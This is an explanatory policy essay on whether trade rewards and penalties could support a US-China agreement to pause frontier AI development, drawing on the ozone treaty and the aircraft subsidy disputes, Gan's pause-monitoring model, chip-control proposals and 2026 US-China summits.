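The Montreal Protocol is the best-known treaty to enforce a limit through trade. In 1987 two dozen governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. These chemicals, used in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer. Each country would pay the full cost of its own cuts but get only a share of the benefit, so each had a reason to leave the cuts to others. Factories could also have moved to countries that stayed out of the treaty.

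Negotiators used trade to deal with both problems. From 1990, members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export them to non-members. Members also agreed to ban imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, from non-members. A non-member could avoid the bans by proving that it met the limits.

Each country that joined left outsiders with fewer trading partners, which made staying out more expensive. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, partly to keep its customers. Every member of the United Nations has now joined, and governments have tightened the original limits to a complete phase-out of CFCs.

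Funding and industry support helped the trade bans achieve this. China and India refused to join until rich countries offered to help pay for the change. In 1990 rich countries set up a fund worth up to $240 million over three years, and China and India had both joined by 1992. DuPont, the largest producer, had supported an international limit since 1986 and stood to profit from selling substitutes.

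The bans were mainly a way of getting countries to join. Governments were gentler with members that fell behind. When Russia missed the 1996 deadline for ending production, donors paid to close its factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, and later studies traced much of the increase to eastern China. China cracked down on illegal producers and emissions fell again, without other countries cutting off trade with China.

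Scientists detected the cheating from air samples, without entering a factory. But it took them more than five years, which would be far too slow for an agreement on AI.

### The aircraft subsidy agreements

Boeing and Airbus are the textbook example of a subsidy contest, and their governments have twice tried to limit it. In 1992 the United States and the European Community agreed to these terms:

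- Governments could lend a company up to 33% of the cost of developing a new airliner, and the company had to repay the money within 17 years.
- Governments could not subsidise production.
- Indirect help, such as the benefits of military and space research, could not exceed 3% of the national industry's yearly civil sales, or 4% of any one company's.

The limits on loans mostly affected Europe, and those on indirect help mostly affected America. Loans are fairly easy to measure, but the two sides never agreed on how much Pentagon research contracts were worth to airliner development.

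The agreement had no penalty of its own, and either side could leave. In 2003 Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing for the first time. The same year, Washington State offered Boeing tax breaks worth about $3.2 billion to build its next airliner there. In October 2004 the United States withdrew from the agreement and filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) against the European loans. The European Union filed one against American support the same day.

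The WTO eventually found that both sides had broken its rules and let each retaliate. The United States could put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year from 2019, and the EU on about $4 billion of American goods from 2020. These penalties had some effect. Washington State ended its main tax break for aircraft makers in 2020, and Airbus agreed to pay France and Spain more for its loans. By then the dispute had lasted more than 15 years, and airlines had been flying the disputed aircraft for most of that time.

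In June 2021 the two sides suspended the tariffs for five years. They promised to finance aircraft makers on market terms and to work together against unfair support in other countries, by which they mainly meant China. A wider trade deal in August 2025 spared European aircraft and parts from Trump's new tariffs. The 2021 suspension was due to end in July 2026 unless they extended it. The right to retaliate does not expire, so the truce only postponed the dispute over subsidies.

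### What AI has in common with them

| | CFCs | Airliner subsidies | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see | Emissions, after some years | Loans, but little of the indirect help | Large data centres, but not what they are computing |
| Producers that matter | A limited number of chemical companies | Two | Perhaps ten |
| Alternative to what the limit forbids | Substitute chemicals | Commercial loans | None as good, if capability is the aim |
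| Gain from cheating | Modest profit | Aircraft sales | Possibly military dominance |

AI most resembles the two precedents in having few producers. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the goods that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. He expects frontier training to remain so large and expensive that regulators need to watch only five to ten companies. His forecast depends on progress continuing to require more compute, and he accepts that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the case.

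A more serious difference is that DuPont could sell another chemical, while a company barred from training a more capable model has nothing equivalent to offer. The aircraft agreement also suggests that limiting visible support pushes governments towards support that is harder to count, and a cap on AI subsidies would have the same weakness.

Both precedents also had advantages that an American and Chinese agreement would lack. Members of the ozone treaty could threaten outsiders with the loss of most of the world's market. The aircraft truce was between allies who were both worried about a third country.

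### Why inspectors can be a threat

In 2020, the American political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked why arms control is so rare when arms races cost both sides so much. They argue that an agreement needs enough inspection to show each side that the other is keeping it, but that the same inspection can reveal where to attack. Agreement is possible only if some level of inspection gives enough assurance without revealing too much, and often no such level exists.

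They find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. These cases account for almost 40% of the world's arms spending in the past two centuries. Iraq is the clearest case. United Nations inspectors looking for banned weapons wanted access to the security services that also protected Saddam Hussein. In early 1999, weeks after American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services. Saddam had reason to fear inspectors even at sites where he had nothing illegal to hide.

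In the Cold War, the superpowers first limited what they could count from space. The 1972 agreement covered missile launchers, which satellites can photograph, but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union did not accept regular inspections on its own territory until 1987.

Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. An inspector inside could find out more, but might also learn how to sabotage the building or steal the model. Belfield describes a less intrusive method: an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether a chip is in use, but not what it is computing. An army would probably accept this more readily than a visit, but the method covers only chips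 the auditor already knows about.

### How long a pause could last

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries, one six months ahead of the other. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is learning from what the leader has done. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining capability gap each month and, at the start, accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

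If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, there is less and less left to learn, so the follower slows down. If its own research runs at a constant speed, it catches up after

T = ln(1 + u)/δ

months, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is how many times faster diffusion is than the follower's own research when the leader stops. If u is 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead. Gan's full model also has the follower's own research speeding up, and there the follower needs 12 months to make up six.

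Twelve months is also the longest that the leader can pause alone without losing its place. If both countries pause, the gap stays the same, but a secret programme could close it faster the later it starts, because each country keeps adding chips. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months after one year of the pause and in 5.7 months after two. The leader has to discover the programme and restart its own research within that time.

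Whether both countries will accept enough monitoring depends on what they have at stake. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one breaks the agreement while the other stays paused, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. These payoffs make the race a prisoner's dilemma, so neither country would pause without monitoring. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country resumes racing and both get 1.0.

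Let w be the number of months available to respond, and m the average number of discoveries per month that inspectors would make if there were a secret programme to find. They catch it in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating stops being worthwhile when

m ≥ 0.383/w.

The 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5, where 2.2 is what a country gains over racing if its cheating goes unanswered and 1.5 is what it gains from mutual restraint. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than that 1.5. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause.

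| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after paying for it (a race is worth 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned three-year pause remains that a cheat could no longer catch up before the pause ends. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries can't agree at all. If the leader needs two months to restart its research, the agreement can last only until month 10.9, instead of month 18.9. Gan also considers an agreement that commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader. This makes the pause more valuable to both countries, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

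### What the dates depend on

Gan calls his inputs illustrative, and nobody has measured what governments would pay for monitoring or how highly they value being first. The dates are useful for comparing terms of an agreement, but they aren't predictions.

His example also requires surprisingly little monitoring. At the start of the pause, inspectors need to catch only 32% of secret programmes in time to make cheating not worth the risk. A government might not accept an agreement that a determined cheat could break successfully two times out of three. By Gan's formulas, a 90% chance of detection would cost each country 5.2 at the start, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring, not the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspectors reveal too much.

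He also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself, for instance because the cheat can use its temporary advantage to attack. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains nothing by cheating. In his example, even a leader that does nothing for the full three years still finishes ahead after it restarts.

The more dangerous the race is, the less believable the threat to restart it. Governments in Gan's example take a fairly mild view of the danger, with a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race. The chance is 80% in the scenario behind the rest of his model. At 80%, the leader would rather let a cheater continue than restart the race, so its threat isn't believable and monitoring can't deter cheating. Safety research during the pause makes racing less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after about six months. The agreement therefore works only from month 6.1 to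 month 10.4.

Cutting off a country's exports doesn't make a catastrophe more likely, so a government too frightened to punish cheating by restarting the race could still impose tariffs. Gan's model doesn't include trade, but we can add it. Suppose a pause gives each country trade benefits worth 0.1, which a cheating country keeps unless it is caught. These benefits equal a fifteenth of what each country gains from pausing. The shortest workable response time then falls from 6.89 months to about 6.1, and the agreement lasts until about month 22, roughly three months longer than without trade.

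Chips are a poor choice for this reward. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research goes only as fast as it would with 1.7% of the leader's compute. China has about a fifth of America's capacity. Gan's closest case to that gives the follower the equivalent of about 18% of the leader's compute and lets it rely less on diffusion. At the start, the follower would then need 7.6 months to catch up, and the agreement can last only until month 2.5. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement could last until roughly month 18. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research, it needs 4.4 months to catch up, and no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost.

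A leading country that rewards its rival with chips therefore leaves itself less time to respond if the rival cheats. Rewarding the rival with lower tariffs or market access avoids this problem. Renting it chips in the leader's own data centres would reduce the problem, because the leader could cut off access the same day.

### Slowing the follower

Gan also considers what happens if the leader can slow its rival. Chip controls affect the follower's own research, while better protection against theft and copying affects diffusion. The risks below are for a pause by the leader alone, for as long as it can stay ahead:

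| Change | Follower's catch-up time | Chance of a global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Growth of the follower's research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Follower's own research 25% slower | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 18% |

Each measure gives the leader more time to respond and, in an agreement, would reduce the monitoring needed to deter the follower. Halving diffusion helps most in the table, but the table compares changes of different sizes. Small cuts of either kind are about equally effective, with a 10% reduction adding around 0.6 months.

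This is in tension with Gan's earlier result that companies race less when they publish everything, because the same publications would help a foreign follower catch up. To get both benefits, a government would have to let its own companies share findings with each other while keeping those findings from the rival, which looks very hard when so many researchers work across borders.

The risks in the table assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the transition to AI that surpasses human experts. This assumption matters even more for an agreement. Under that assumption, a two-year pause by both countries leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe, compared with 80% if they race. But if the follower goes on to build its own system with weaker safety research, the chance is 79% even after the pause.

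### Three proposals

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is the most direct proposal for rewarding restraint with chips. He models it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with nuclear energy. An international agency would certify countries that properly regulate their frontier AI developers, and only those countries could import the most advanced chips. He would start with a registry that gives each of these chips an identity, then add random audits and on-chip security features.

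The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed Chips for Peace in 2024, naming it after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Under the plan, America and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting them.

Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would stop frontier development in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

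| | Offer | Check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Imports of advanced chips | International certification, a chip registry and audits | No more imports |
| Chips for Peace | A share in the benefits of AI | Mainly each member's own regulator | Export controls on outsiders |
| Plan A | The rival pauses too | Declared compute, chip counts, audited data centres and open research | In Gan's model, the rival restarts |

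The two chip proposals put pressure on countries that import chips. They would work well on a country such as Saudi Arabia, which has money for data centres but can't make the chips. China would be harder to influence this way. It has held back from buying H200s that Washington had already approved, so it may not put much value on an offer of more chips.

Neither proposal gives anyone much power over the United States, whose companies design the best chips. The United States could break its promise to regulate its developers and still get chips, unless Taiwan or the Netherlands punished their main protector. China could threaten to withhold minerals, but neither proposal relies mainly on penalties that each side could impose on the other. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar imbalance, since it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons with only a vague duty to disarm.

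Plan A restrains both leading countries, so it comes closest to ending the race between them, but it uses hardly any trade. The five-year pause it asks for is longer than Gan's model can support in any version he reports, although his pause begins at a lower level of capability and the comparison is rough. Open research helps inspectors, but it would also let a country that planned to cheat copy its rival's methods first. Cheaper monitoring or stopping compute growth would help more, because that growth shortens the response time.

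All three proposals face a practical problem because nobody can yet count the world's advanced chips. The American bill to track chip exports would be a first step towards the registry Belfield wants, though the bill's supporters intend it to keep chips from China.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By early December 2026, the United States and China had discussed AI and trade at the same meetings, but neither had accepted any limit on AI development in return for economic terms.

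At their summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. Officials then held AI talks before the leaders' September summit in Washington. Biden's officials had already discussed AI with their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024, though *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls the new talks the two countries' first AI dialogue.

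At the Washington summit, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They also agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028 (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Trump ruled out closer cooperation on the technology itself, saying that America leads by at least a year and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

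The incident channel might help if an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, but that depends on details the governments haven't published. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer the call. VOA noted in mid-November that Bessent hadn't said whether the channel was working yet. He did say he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

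Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship.

The main result on AI was the spoken understanding that humans must take part in military decisions. It resembles Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but it covers much more. The Chinese version is broader still, because in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, without singling out the armed forces. Udinmwen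 (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. An outsider would also struggle to check compliance, because a weapon looks the same whether or not a person approved the target.

Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and he wants American laboratories to keep their lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump sounded more open to rules. He said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times). He didn't say what the regulations would be.

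A bargain that exchanged trade for restraint would also need a forum for negotiating it. The Board of Trade, which first met by video on 13 November, handles only goods that neither government considers sensitive, such as farm products and holiday decorations. It does not cover advanced chips, which Washington decides on separately. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Straits Times, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".
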